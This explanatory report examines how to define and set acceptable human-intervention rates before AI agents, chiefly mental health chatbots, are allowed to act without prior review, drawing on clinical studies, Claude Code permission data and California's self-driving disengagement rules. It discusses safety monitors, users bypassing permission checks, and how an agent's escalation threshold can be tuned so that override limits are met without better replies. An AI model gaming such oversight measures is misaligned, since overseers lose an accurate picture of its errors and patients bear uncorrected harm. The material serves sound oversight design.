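# Setting acceptable human-intervention rates when AI agents move from supervised to autonomous operation

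## Supervised and autonomous operation, and why an intervention rate decides between them

Many AI agents start under supervision, with people approving or correcting their output, and later act alone. One measure for deciding when to make that change is the intervention rate, or how often a person had to step in. For example, a mental health service might have a chatbot draft a reply to every message, which a clinician reads, corrects and sends. After a few months, the clinician changes very little. Other patients need the time the clinician spends on this review, so someone must decide whether the chatbot can send replies without it.

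A crisis hotline in India works in nearly this way. Since March 2025, its counsellors, who answer people over WhatsApp, have been able to request an AI draft at any point in a conversation and then send, edit or discard it. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent in the first seven months. The counsellors had substantially rewritten 27,778 of them, about 29%. Nobody could work out from these figures how much harm the supervision prevents, even though the rate looks far too high for counsellors to stop reviewing drafts. Of the rewrites, 55% removed a question and a third removed an expression of empathy, often to let the client lead or to match the counsellor's own style, and none of the researchers' categories recorded whether a draft was unsafe. The count also excludes drafts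 that counsellors discarded entirely.

### Agents and the stages of supervision

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as sending a message or updating a record. A language model alone only produces text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers add to it: memory that lasts between sessions, reusable written procedures, standard connections to other programs, and a layer of software that runs the steps in order and checks the results. The step where a person approves an action is part of that layer, so an organisation can remove it without changing the model.

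Supervision usually loosens in stages. First the agent only observes, reading real cases without passing its conclusions to anyone. Then it drafts, and a person approves each draft before it takes effect. Later it acts first and a person reviews the output afterwards (retrospective review). Finally it acts alone and people check a sample. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies similar stages to each skill separately, so one agent might book appointments alone while a person still approves everything it writes to a patient.

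Operation is supervised when a person reviews outputs before they take effect, or watches live and can take over. It is autonomous when outputs take effect without either safeguard, however many people check them later. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) mentions Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, but Mo is still autonomous by this definition, because the patient has already read a bad reply by the time the physician finds it and can only phone to correct it.

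### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of autonomy

The literature on oversight distinguishes a "human in the loop," who intervenes inside the decision cycle, from a "human on the loop," who monitors the system and steps in when needed (*ProofAgent Harness*, 2026). These terms do not correspond exactly to supervised and autonomous operation. Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients of a Boston clinic describe their symptoms to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, before an urgent care appointment. A physician followed each chat live by screen share, ready to interrupt, but did not approve messages in advance. Most people would call that on-the-loop monitoring, yet the operation was supervised, because a physician watched every conversation and could have stopped it.

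Reviewing everything adds to salary costs, and Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that it can also make a service less safe. People struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour, and as an agent improves, its errors become rarer and reviewing becomes duller. They describe a coaching chatbot that clients of the company Grow Therapy have used between therapy sessions in 352,649 conversations. A second model reads each client message alongside the coach. If it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation, and clinicians then read the safety events, a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as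 often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This is decent evidence that the flags direct attention well, but it doesn't compare the system with a clinician who reads everything. Three of the five authors also work for Grow Therapy, and a fourth advises it.

Some scales divide autonomy more finely than into supervised and autonomous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The well-known levels of driving automation also descend from that scale. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives examples from public offices.

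| Level | Person's role | Who does what | Example from Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person directs the work and the agent helps on request | An official asks about a policy and the agent summarises the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the work | The agent drafts a permit assessment and the official edits sections |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The agent plans a regulatory review and asks which statutes come first |
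| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when stuck or before a consequential step | The agent completes a case file and waits for sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything while the person monitors | Compliance checks run end to end and a supervisor reads the exceptions |

The Indian hotline sits at level 1, because counsellors call on the tool when they want it. The chatbot whose every reply a clinician approves is at level 4, if we treat each reply as a consequential step. Letting the clinician stop reading the replies moves the chatbot towards level 5, but rarely all the way. Feng and colleagues reserve that level for agents whose user has no control except an emergency off-switch, and a health service will normally keep some way for hard cases to reach a person.

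Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. Good performance therefore never raises an agent's autonomy level by itself; someone has to decide to raise it and have a reason for doing so. Safin and Balta add that higher autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so an organisation that removes approval may also have to restrict what the agent can do, for instance by letting it write drafts that a caseworker can amend but not letting it make final submissions.

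### Interventions, overrides and escalations

An intervention is any act by which a person changes, blocks, takes over or supplements what the agent would have done. Approving a draft unchanged does not count. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary and unplanned change after which the automated process resumes. He concludes that if people routinely have to intervene, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

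An intervention is an override if a human starts it by rejecting or correcting an output the agent was ready to release, and an escalation if the agent or its monitoring software starts it by handing the case to a person. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per stated unit of work, such as a message, conversation or user.

An intervention rate can change substantially depending on what counts as an intervention. The physicians watching AMIE had four criteria, fixed in advance, for stopping a chat, and stopped none of the 100. On three occasions they spoke to the patient during or after the chat to rule out an emergency, explain when to seek urgent care, or correct a mistake about the date of an operation. The rate is 0% if only stops count and 3% if any correction or addition does. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8%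 of participants set off an automated safety alert and that staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours. No participant met the study's criteria for outreach, so the pilot's escalation rate was 8% but its rate of necessary outreach was zero.

### The argument for using a rate

Few people dispute that autonomy should follow performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) takes much the same position on its four stages, from assisted agents to governed autonomy, but gives no figure for when an agent should advance. Setting an intervention rate is an attempt to specify how agents should demonstrate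 their reliability.

In supervised work, the agent writes its draft before a person changes anything, so every reviewed case records what the agent would have done alone. Laboratory tests can't provide this record for real patients. The record is clearest for single outputs. In a long conversation, a correction to the third reply changes what the patient writes next, so nobody learns how the uncorrected exchange would have continued.

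The next premise is that people intervene on the outputs they would not accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) relies on it when it recommends automatically detecting substantial physician edits to an agent's clinical notes as a signal of how well the agent fits its task. The premise holds only if the intervention rate counts edits as well as refusals. In the simulated consultations of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), overseeing physicians accepted the message to the patient, after any edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but they judged that on average 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. The acceptance figure alone would make the drafts seem nearly ready to send without review.

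If interventions are rare and mild, the argument continues, removing prior review adds little harm. This step is arithmetic. Sort the failures into severity classes, groups that experts judge similarly harmful. For each class k, let r(k) be the share of outputs in which reviewers now correct such a failure, and h(k) the average harm when one reaches a patient. With N outputs a week,

added harm per week = N × [r(1)h(1) + r(2)h(2) + …].

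Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies a week and clinicians intervene in 2% of them. Without prior review, 200 replies a week would go out uncorrected. If all 200 are clumsy in tone, the service may well accept that. If 199 are clumsy and one overlooks a suicidal statement, the service faces a very different decision, even though the rate is still 2%.

The sum contains only errors that reviewers catch. An error they miss reaches the patient with or without the review, so careless reviewing makes the sum small. A small sum can therefore justify dropping the reviewer without being a reason to trust the agent. Something like this happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which the company attributed largely to habit. In its experiment, paid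 testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made the automated check the default without treating the users' 3% rejection rate as evidence that the agent was safe.

The last premise is that an organisation that sees the results before deciding what is good enough will be tempted to accept them, because less review means more output for the same money. Anthropic reports that business users of the new mode finished about 25% more code changes. Users also reduce review without any policy telling them to. Among Claude Code users, 62% had either bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. If the acceptable intervention rate is written down beforehand, anyone who wants to ignore it at least has to do so openly.

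Weber and Taneja turn the argument into a rule. For each skill, they measure the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a consecutive window that a person corrected. The agent moves up a stage if this rate is at or below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier, any validated automatic quality score also passes, and a named human authorises the step. If the rate later rises too high, the agent automatically moves back down. For example, suppose each window is 200 drafts and the limit is 4%, both invented figures. An agent that needed 14 corrections three windows ago and 6 now has gone from 7% to 3% and qualifies for sign-off. Taken literally, the rule would also hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its rate could not fall below zero. Their pilot, in which a model graded answers to between 40 and 60 prompts per condition, did not test the promotion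 rule.

### Where the argument is weak

Three of its assumptions can fail. One is that reviewers catch the errors. Weber and Taneja concede that the correction rate may be low only because the reviewer has stopped checking.

Another assumption is that future cases will resemble past ones. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that a model which used to answer distressed users with empathy may behave differently after an update. The AMIE study switched models halfway because replies had become slow, so its clean record covers two slightly different agents. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns against carrying a threshold from one hospital to another, and against treating certification on past cases as a substitute for monitoring after launch. Feng and colleagues would have a third party certify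 the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the certificate would lapse whenever the agent or its setting changed. At the Indian hotline, the record could be unrepresentative even if nothing changed, because counsellors choose when to call up a draft. One counsellor told the researchers of being able to write a better reply to high-risk clients without waiting for the tool. If many counsellors do the same, the record will contain the least evidence about conversations in which a bad reply could kill someone.

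The argument also assumes that rare, severe failures will show up during supervision, but a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a run of 100. AMIE's 100 conversations had no stops, but they excluded mental health complaints from the start, so they provide almost no evidence about how often an agent on a crisis line would need to be stopped.

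Pham and colleagues raise a different objection, which counting interventions better would not resolve. They suggest that human review may be a lasting requirement in crisis counselling, rather than a stage on the way to autonomy, because many clients want a person. In earlier research at the same hotline, 21.5% of the clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said outright that they preferred a human. That preference would remain even if an agent went a year without a correction. Scult and colleagues would answer that nobody can staff such review at the scale of the need, and both groups may be right. Pham and colleagues suggest a possible division of the work in which clients willing to talk to an autonomous counsellor do so, with a human available on escalation, and everyone else gets a person. An intervention rate would then apply only to conversations with clients who had agreed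 to talk to an AI.

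## Defining and counting interventions

Suppose a service decides that clinicians may stop approving its chatbot's replies once the intervention rate falls below 2%. Two people could apply that rule to the same month of records and reach opposite decisions, because it doesn't specify which acts count as interventions, what to divide their number by, or whether to include interventions that turned out to be unnecessary.

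### Which acts count

Overrides vary in strength. Herrmann distinguishes rejecting an output, modifying it, and changing the data, thresholds or rules behind it, either for one case or for a whole type of future case. In one of his examples, factory software warns that a pump is about to fail. An operator who thinks the warnings come too early can reject each one or raise the pressure threshold that triggers them. Raising the threshold leaves her fewer warnings to reject, so her rejection count falls even though the software predicts failures no better than before. She might also ignore a warning on purpose, with a spare pump ready, to find out whether the prediction was right, which is an override but not evidence of an error.

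Stylistic edits are the hardest interventions to count in written work. The counsellors at the Indian hotline often rewrote drafts to match their own style, and a rate that includes such edits partly measures taste. Excluding them means deciding which edits are stylistic, which can be unclear when, for example, a counsellor deletes a question from a reply for reasons that could be taste or clinical judgement. Logging every edit and classifying it afterwards is safer than letting busy reviewers decide which edits to record.

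Client requests for a human and later corrections are neither overrides nor escalations. Requests need their own count because a client may simply prefer a human or may have noticed a failure that the reviewer missed. A later correction, such as a phone call the next day to put right bad advice, counts toward the conversation in which the error occurred. If the service allows 30 days for errors to surface, the latest month's figures will always look better than they should.

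Automated corrections need a separate log as well. When Claude Code's automated check blocks a risky command, the agent usually either finds another route, which requires no human intervention, or asks the user for permission. According to Anthropic, the program returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block. An organisation that installs such a filter can therefore lower its human intervention rate without improving the agent.

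### What to divide by

A limit of 2% per reply can allow interventions in a much larger share of conversations. In 1,000 conversations with 20 agent replies each, it allows 400 interventions. If every reply in the affected conversations needs one, they affect 20 conversations, or 2%. If no conversation has more than one, they affect 400, or 40%. If they fall at random, the share of conversations with at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

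The intervention rate also depends on whether you count conversations or clients. If 1.5% of conversations need an intervention, independently of one another, a client who has 20 conversations has about a 26% chance that at least one will need it. In reality, some clients are at much higher risk than others, so interventions will cluster among fewer clients, each affected more often.

Interventions per hour are useful for staffing but poor for judging an agent, because they double when the number of conversations per hour doubles. For safety decisions, the conversation or the client is usually a better unit, because one bad reply can harm a client however many good ones surround it. The reply is the natural unit for measuring how much clinicians edit.

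### Was the intervention necessary?

An intervention was necessary if leaving the agent alone would have led to a result that was unacceptable for the service. Nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, so someone has to estimate it.

When a test driver takes over from a self-driving car, the company's engineers replay the moment in software and let the simulated car carry on, to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. Google counted a takeover as a real incident if the replay ended in contact with something, according to *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, a post by Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's car project. Waymo, which grew out of that project, concedes that replays can't predict the outcome exactly, but argues that they can be more realistic than ordinary simulations because they use the surrounding traffic's real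 movements up to the takeover (VentureBeat, *Waymo’s driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*).

Conversations are harder to replay. A service could have a language model play the client and continue from the uncorrected reply, but the real client might have ignored the reply or stopped writing altogether. In practice a clinician will read the transcript and judge whether the correction was needed, and that judgement can be wrong. When a correction works, the client is fine the next day, so the correction looks unnecessary. Rare harms cause a similar problem. Suppose a certain kind of bad reply would harm one client in 50. A reviewer who asks whether this particular client would have been harmed will usually answer no, and will label nearly all such corrections unnecessary, even though the service would want every one of them made.

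A better question is whether a competent clinician, knowing only what was on the screen at the time, would have let the reply go out. Answering it doesn't require predicting the client's reaction. Some cases will still be undecided, and the service should report them as such.

### One month of records, four rates

In this invented example, a chatbot drafts 20 replies in each of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians read all 20,000 before they go out. For simplicity, the chatbot keeps drafting even after a person takes over.

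- Clinicians make 500 stylistic edits.
- They override 60 replies on substance, in 40 conversations.
- The agent escalates 30 other conversations, once each.
- A panel reviews these 70 conversations and finds the intervention necessary in 15 and unnecessary in 45. It can't decide about the other 10.

| What the service counts | Calculation | Rate | Is it within a 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits, overrides and escalations, per reply | 590 / 20,000 | 2.95% | No |
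| Substantive overrides and escalations, per reply | 90 / 20,000 | 0.45% | Yes |
| Conversations with a substantive override or an escalation | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% | No |
| Conversations in which the panel found the intervention necessary | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% | Yes |

All four calculations are correct, so a manager who already wants a particular decision can find a rate to support it. Small changes in what is counted can also change the result. If the denominator includes 20,000 messages written by the clients, 2.95% becomes about 1.5% and passes. If the 10 undecided cases count as necessary, 1.5% becomes 2.5% and fails. When the decision is whether to remove a safeguard, doubtful cases should count against the agent.

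### Why overrides and escalations need separate limits

The 7% in the table is the sum of two rates: clinicians overrode the agent in 4% of conversations, and the agent escalated another 3%. Two other agents could have the same total but behave very differently. In 1,000 conversations, a cautious agent that hands over anything difficult could escalate 60 and be overridden in 10, while a bolder one could escalate 5 and be overridden in 65.

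Under supervision, clinicians intervene equally often with the cautious agent and the bold one. Once clinicians stop reading replies before they are sent, they can no longer override them, but the agents still escalate. Per 1,000 conversations, the cautious agent would then leave uncorrected errors in 10 and escalate 60 to staff, while the bold agent would leave uncorrected errors in 65 and escalate 5. Because their combined rates are equal, both agents would meet a given limit on that rate or both would exceed it. An agent could meet a limit on overrides alone by escalating everything, or a limit on escalations alone by never asking for help.

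Developers can shift an agent from one pattern to the other just by changing how confident it must be before it continues alone. The override rate will then fall even though the agent writes the same replies as before. Setting separate limits for overrides and escalations makes this shift visible. The escalation limit also needs a quality check, because 30 escalations could all be sensible handovers, or they could all be unnecessary ones from an agent that missed the cases that mattered.

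### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" and miles driven each year. A disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies also had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated each one, which roughly separates escalations from overrides.

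The definition let each company decide when safety had required a takeover. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) worded it that way so that manufacturers would not report every routine disengagement. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. This produced many thousands of disengagements a year, the vast majority of which Waymo considered routine and unrelated to safety.

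Other companies counted disengagements differently. In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Templeton calls the numbers almost meaningless for this reason. AutoX, Cruise and Waymo each reported more than 20,000 miles between disengagements that year, which could mean that their cars were excellent or that they reported only the takeovers they thought necessary. Companies also told their test drivers to take over whenever they were in doubt, and some drivers doubt the car sooner than others. Some companies tested on highways and others on crowded city streets. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, by the law firm Fenwick, adds that the measure rewarded companies for choosing easier tests.

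The California DMV first tried to fix the measure. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports of all disengagements in standard categories, including those that a company's simulations later showed to be unnecessary. The only exceptions were planned tests and cars reaching the edge of their permitted area. Manufacturers objected that test drivers often disengage for routine reasons, and the department relented. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety.

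The rules adopted in April 2026 replace them with narrower events, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When a test driver is on board, companies report each time the driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. For cars with no driver, they report each "immobilization", a stop in a live traffic lane after which a person has to retrieve or drive the car. Companies must also report miles travelled and, during testing, hard braking. Hard braking means a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

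Only the braking rule is precise enough that two companies with the same log would get the same count. Whether a takeover followed a malfunction is partly a matter of opinion, and a takeover may not count if the car was working as designed but made a bad decision. That exclusion would make the measure useless for a chatbot, because usually nothing has malfunctioned when a language model writes a dangerous reply.

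The immobilisation reports correct a different mistake. Driverless cars had been getting stuck in traffic often enough to become a public nuisance, but the DMV knew of this only from social media and the news. The old rules also didn't require disengagement reports from companies with a deployment permit, the permit needed to charge passengers, so the state stopped receiving them when the cars moved from testing to commercial service. An organisation that counts only overrides will likewise lose its measure when it lets its agent act alone, unless it has already begun to count later corrections.

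### When the rate changes but the agent does not

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic studied this among Claude Code users in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does after each instruction), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

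A higher interruption rate among experienced users does not show that the agent serves them worse. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has switched approvals off can only interrupt. As users switch approvals off, their overrides shift from refusals to interruptions. Counting only interruptions therefore makes the agent seem to get worse. Counting only refusals makes it seem to improve, because people who have switched approvals off never see a request to refuse.

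The turn may also have changed as a unit of measurement. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, although the median stayed near 45 seconds. If experienced users assign longer tasks, each turn contains more work that could need interrupting. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study, reports that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as users interrupted it. Counting only interruptions on such tasks would miss about two-thirds of the times a person had to get involved.

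The intervention rate also depends on the product's default settings and on what users are asked to approve. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. The company has since changed that default, so later figures won't be comparable. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

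A falling intervention rate can mean that the agent has improved, that the cases have become easier or that the reviewers are tired. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although the commands had not become any safer. A service should therefore record how people were supervising the agent whenever it records a rate, and compare rates only between periods with the same supervision arrangement.

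### A template for a complete definition

A usable definition of the override rate for the invented service might be the share of all conversations in which a clinician rejected or corrected at least one reply on substance before it went out. The escalation rate needs a similar definition. The table lists what the service should write down before it starts counting.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
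| Agent and setting | Named model version; text conversations with adult clients |
| Supervision | A clinician approves every reply in advance |
| Acts that count | Substantive overrides, escalations, and corrections made within 30 days |
| Acts logged separately | Stylistic edits, clients' requests for a person, automated blocks, changes to settings |
| Unit | Conversation; several overrides in one conversation count once |
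| Denominator | Every conversation the agent took part in, including abandoned ones and those where the clinician discarded the draft |
| Test of necessity | Would a competent clinician, seeing only what was on the screen, have let the reply go out? |
| Who decides | Two clinicians outside the product team; undecided cases count as necessary |
| Figures reported | Overrides, escalations and later corrections separately, both in total and necessary only |
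| Limits | One for each rate and severity class, fixed before counting begins |
| When to restart the count | After any change to the model, the escalation setting or the way people supervise |

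## Setting the acceptable rate with domain experts

An organisation cannot work out the limits in the template by counting interventions. Statistical methods also need the limit as an input. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how to use expert evaluations to certify that the answers an agent releases stay within an organisation's error tolerance, but the organisation has to supply that tolerance. Published figures don't help much either. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* suggests a minimum accuracy of about 60–70% for drafts that a clinician always reviews and 75–85% for tools that find evidence for a clinician, but it stresses that these numbers are illustrative and that each service must set its own.

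A service can get its own figures from a panel of experts:

1. Choose the panel, publish its members' interests, and fix the rule for turning their answers into limits.
2. List the ways the agent can fail.
3. Sort the failures into severity classes.
4. Ask each member privately for the highest tolerable rate in each class, with reasons.
5. Show everyone the spread of answers without names.
6. Discuss the reasons.
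7. Ask again, privately.
8. Apply the rule and record who still disagrees, and why.

### Who sits on the panel

The panel needs practising clinicians from more than one profession, including some who would receive the agent's escalations. A panel drawn from one specialty may just reproduce that specialty's habits. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, about 21% of radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists wanted AI screening tools to make fewer errors than the best specialist, but only 10.5% of ophthalmologists did.

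Setting the rate also needs people who have used such services, because they bear the risk and their priorities can differ from what professionals expect. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports that patients' acceptance depended mostly on the error rate and on whether anyone or anything checked the result, and much less on whether a human or an AI made the decision.

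A panel can include such people and still give them little influence. *Development of a trigger tool to identify adverse events and no-harm incidents* describes a children's cancer panel of 36 professionals, most of whom met online, and three parents, who took part only in writing. If a panel like this decides by median, three of its 39 members can hardly move the result. By contrast, *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide* describes giving people with lived experience equal footing with professionals.

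Operators and a statistician can inform the panel without voting. Operators know how many conversations to expect and who is available to take an escalation at 3 a.m. A statistician can turn rates into expected numbers of clients and warn the panel when a proposed limit is too low for the service ever to test.

Experts who help set the rate should declare their jobs, shares and research funding, and whether the agent could replace work they are paid for. The choice of experts can itself become a public dispute, as it did in Utah over consulting the state's medical board.

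### Listing failures and grading their severity

When reviewers look for failures in the supervised records, they tend to notice what is on the screen. But an agent can also fail by never asking the question that would have revealed a hidden crisis, as Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues point out in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026). Filters miss such failures because there is no harmful text to catch, and a hurried reviewer may miss them too. The panel should therefore list omissions explicitly.

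The panel can adapt an existing scale to rate severity. The clinicians in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a World Health Organization scale with five classes of potential harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. As in the test of necessity, a failure's class should depend on the harm a clinician could have foreseen.

Panels also need a rule for when members disagree about an item's risk class. *Developing the Inpatient Mental Health Pharmaceutical Assessment and Care Tool (IMPACT)*, a study of British mental health pharmacy, classed an item as high risk if at least 75% of panellists gave it one of the top two scores out of seven. It had similar rules for moderate and low risk. An item that splits the panel evenly fits none of these classes, so a service using this rule needs a default, and the more severe class is safer.

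Averaging experts' scores always produces a risk class, but sometimes one that no expert chose. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* describes a study in which 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be for a chatbot to answer various questions directly. The researchers then sorted the questions into five classes by average score. If six clinicians had given a question 1 and seven had given it 5, the average would have been 3.2, or medium risk.

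*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on simulated mental health conversations and found that models with similar overall accuracy differed substantially on high-risk cases. Each class of cases therefore needs its own limit. Three or four classes are probably enough. With ten, most would contain too few cases to test.

### Three ways to ask for a number

In a Delphi survey, a coordinator sends a questionnaire to a panel, shares the anonymous results with them and repeats the questions, usually for two or three rounds. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* traces the method to the US military in the 1950s, which wanted expert opinion without the groupthink and dominant personalities of a round table. A Delphi survey is cheap and lets a junior counsellor contradict a professor. However, consensus has no agreed definition, so the organisers have to choose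 one before they see any answers.

Delphi surveys also tend to leave out the conditions experts attach to their answers, according to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). An expert might accept one failure in 1,000 conversations, but only if a crisis line stays on the screen throughout. If the form has room only for a number, the coordinator will record "1 in 1,000" without the condition.

The Angoff method comes from professional examinations. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate, for each question, the chance that this candidate would get it right. If the average estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pass mark is 2.4 out of 3, or 80%. For a chatbot, the judges could read conversations that contain signs of suicide risk and estimate how often a clinician just good enough to work unsupervised would miss those signs. If they estimate 2%,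 and one conversation in 50 contains such signs, the limit is 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 missed cases per 10,000 conversations.

The Angoff method makes experts think about particular cases and compares the agent with a person, but the experts may imagine a better colleague than the ones they have. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* gave 26 radiologists ten mock versions of the exam. They read 85% of the images correctly but on average passed only four of the ten mocks, though they rated the mocks as slightly harder than the real exam. A service that uses the Angoff method should have some clinicians handle the same cases to see whether they would meet the limit.

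Structured elicitation is designed to estimate quantities that have a true value nobody has measured. Each expert gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. In some versions, the organisers first ask questions whose answers they already know, then give more weight to estimates from the experts who did well.

Nobody can score experts this way on a tolerance, which has no true value. But a tolerance partly depends on facts, and the method can estimate those. Suppose a service has decided to accept at most one serious injury per 100,000 conversations from a certain failure. (What could justify that figure is a moral question.) If the experts' best estimate is that one such failure in 50 leads to a serious injury, the tolerable failure rate is

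(1 / 100,000) ÷ (1 / 50) = 1 in 2,000 conversations.

If the experts' estimates range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, the tolerable rate could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000. The panel can then see how much of its disagreement is about facts.

It is sensible to use structured elicitation for the facts and a Delphi survey for the tolerances, then check the results against an Angoff estimate. A small service that can run only one of these should probably choose the Delphi survey and leave space on the form for experts to add conditions.

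### A Delphi study of psychiatric interviewing

Schmidgall and colleagues, from Google and several universities, trained a language model to conduct psychiatric intake interviews, in which a clinician takes a new patient's history and makes a provisional diagnosis. To decide which conversational skills to test, they recruited 14 experts from eight institutions. The experts had an average of 14.3 years' experience in fields such as clinical psychology, trauma and crisis intervention.

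The researchers started with 20 candidate competencies, each the ability to handle a particular situation, such as a user who is becoming dependent on the AI or who hints at suicide through physical complaints. In the first round, the experts rated each candidate for relevance, clarity and distinctiveness, and reached consensus on 12. The researchers then removed two, merged two into one, revised eight and added five, which made 22. Eleven experts completed the second round, after which 18 competencies remained.

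Each retained item had an item-level content validity index of at least 0.80. This index is the share of raters who consider an item relevant, so at least nine of the 11 raters had to agree. The three experts who dropped out could have changed which items were kept. An item with nine supporters would have had only 64% support among the original 14 experts if all three had rejected it. The researchers later invited the panellists to become co-authors, which gave them a stake in the study's success, though probably not in any particular item.

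Schmidgall and colleagues used this list, and a list of safety risks from a parallel panel, to write 256 deliberately difficult test cases. The trained agent failed to escalate acute risks in 12.9% of them, compared with 30.5% for the same model before training. They concluded that the agent was not ready to work autonomously, and few clinicians would disagree. But the panels decided only what to assess, not what failure rate to tolerate. If the agent had failed in 0.5% of cases, nobody could have used the Delphi results to judge whether that was good enough.

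### How far clinicians disagree about the same reply

Anyone who sets a limit on failures assumes that clinicians can recognise a failure. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm.

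The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The ICC for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

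The lowest figure was for how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that only replies reminding users they were talking to an AI and not a professional earned high marks. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. If both reviewed drafts for the same service, the first might correct nearly all of them on this point and the second almost none.

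Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training would not help, because the psychiatrists understood the scale but wanted different things from a chatbot. The interviews support this well for the limits of AI, but the evidence is weaker for the other qualities, since an ICC is also low when the replies are all about equally good. The study also had only three raters, who saw single replies rather than whole conversations.

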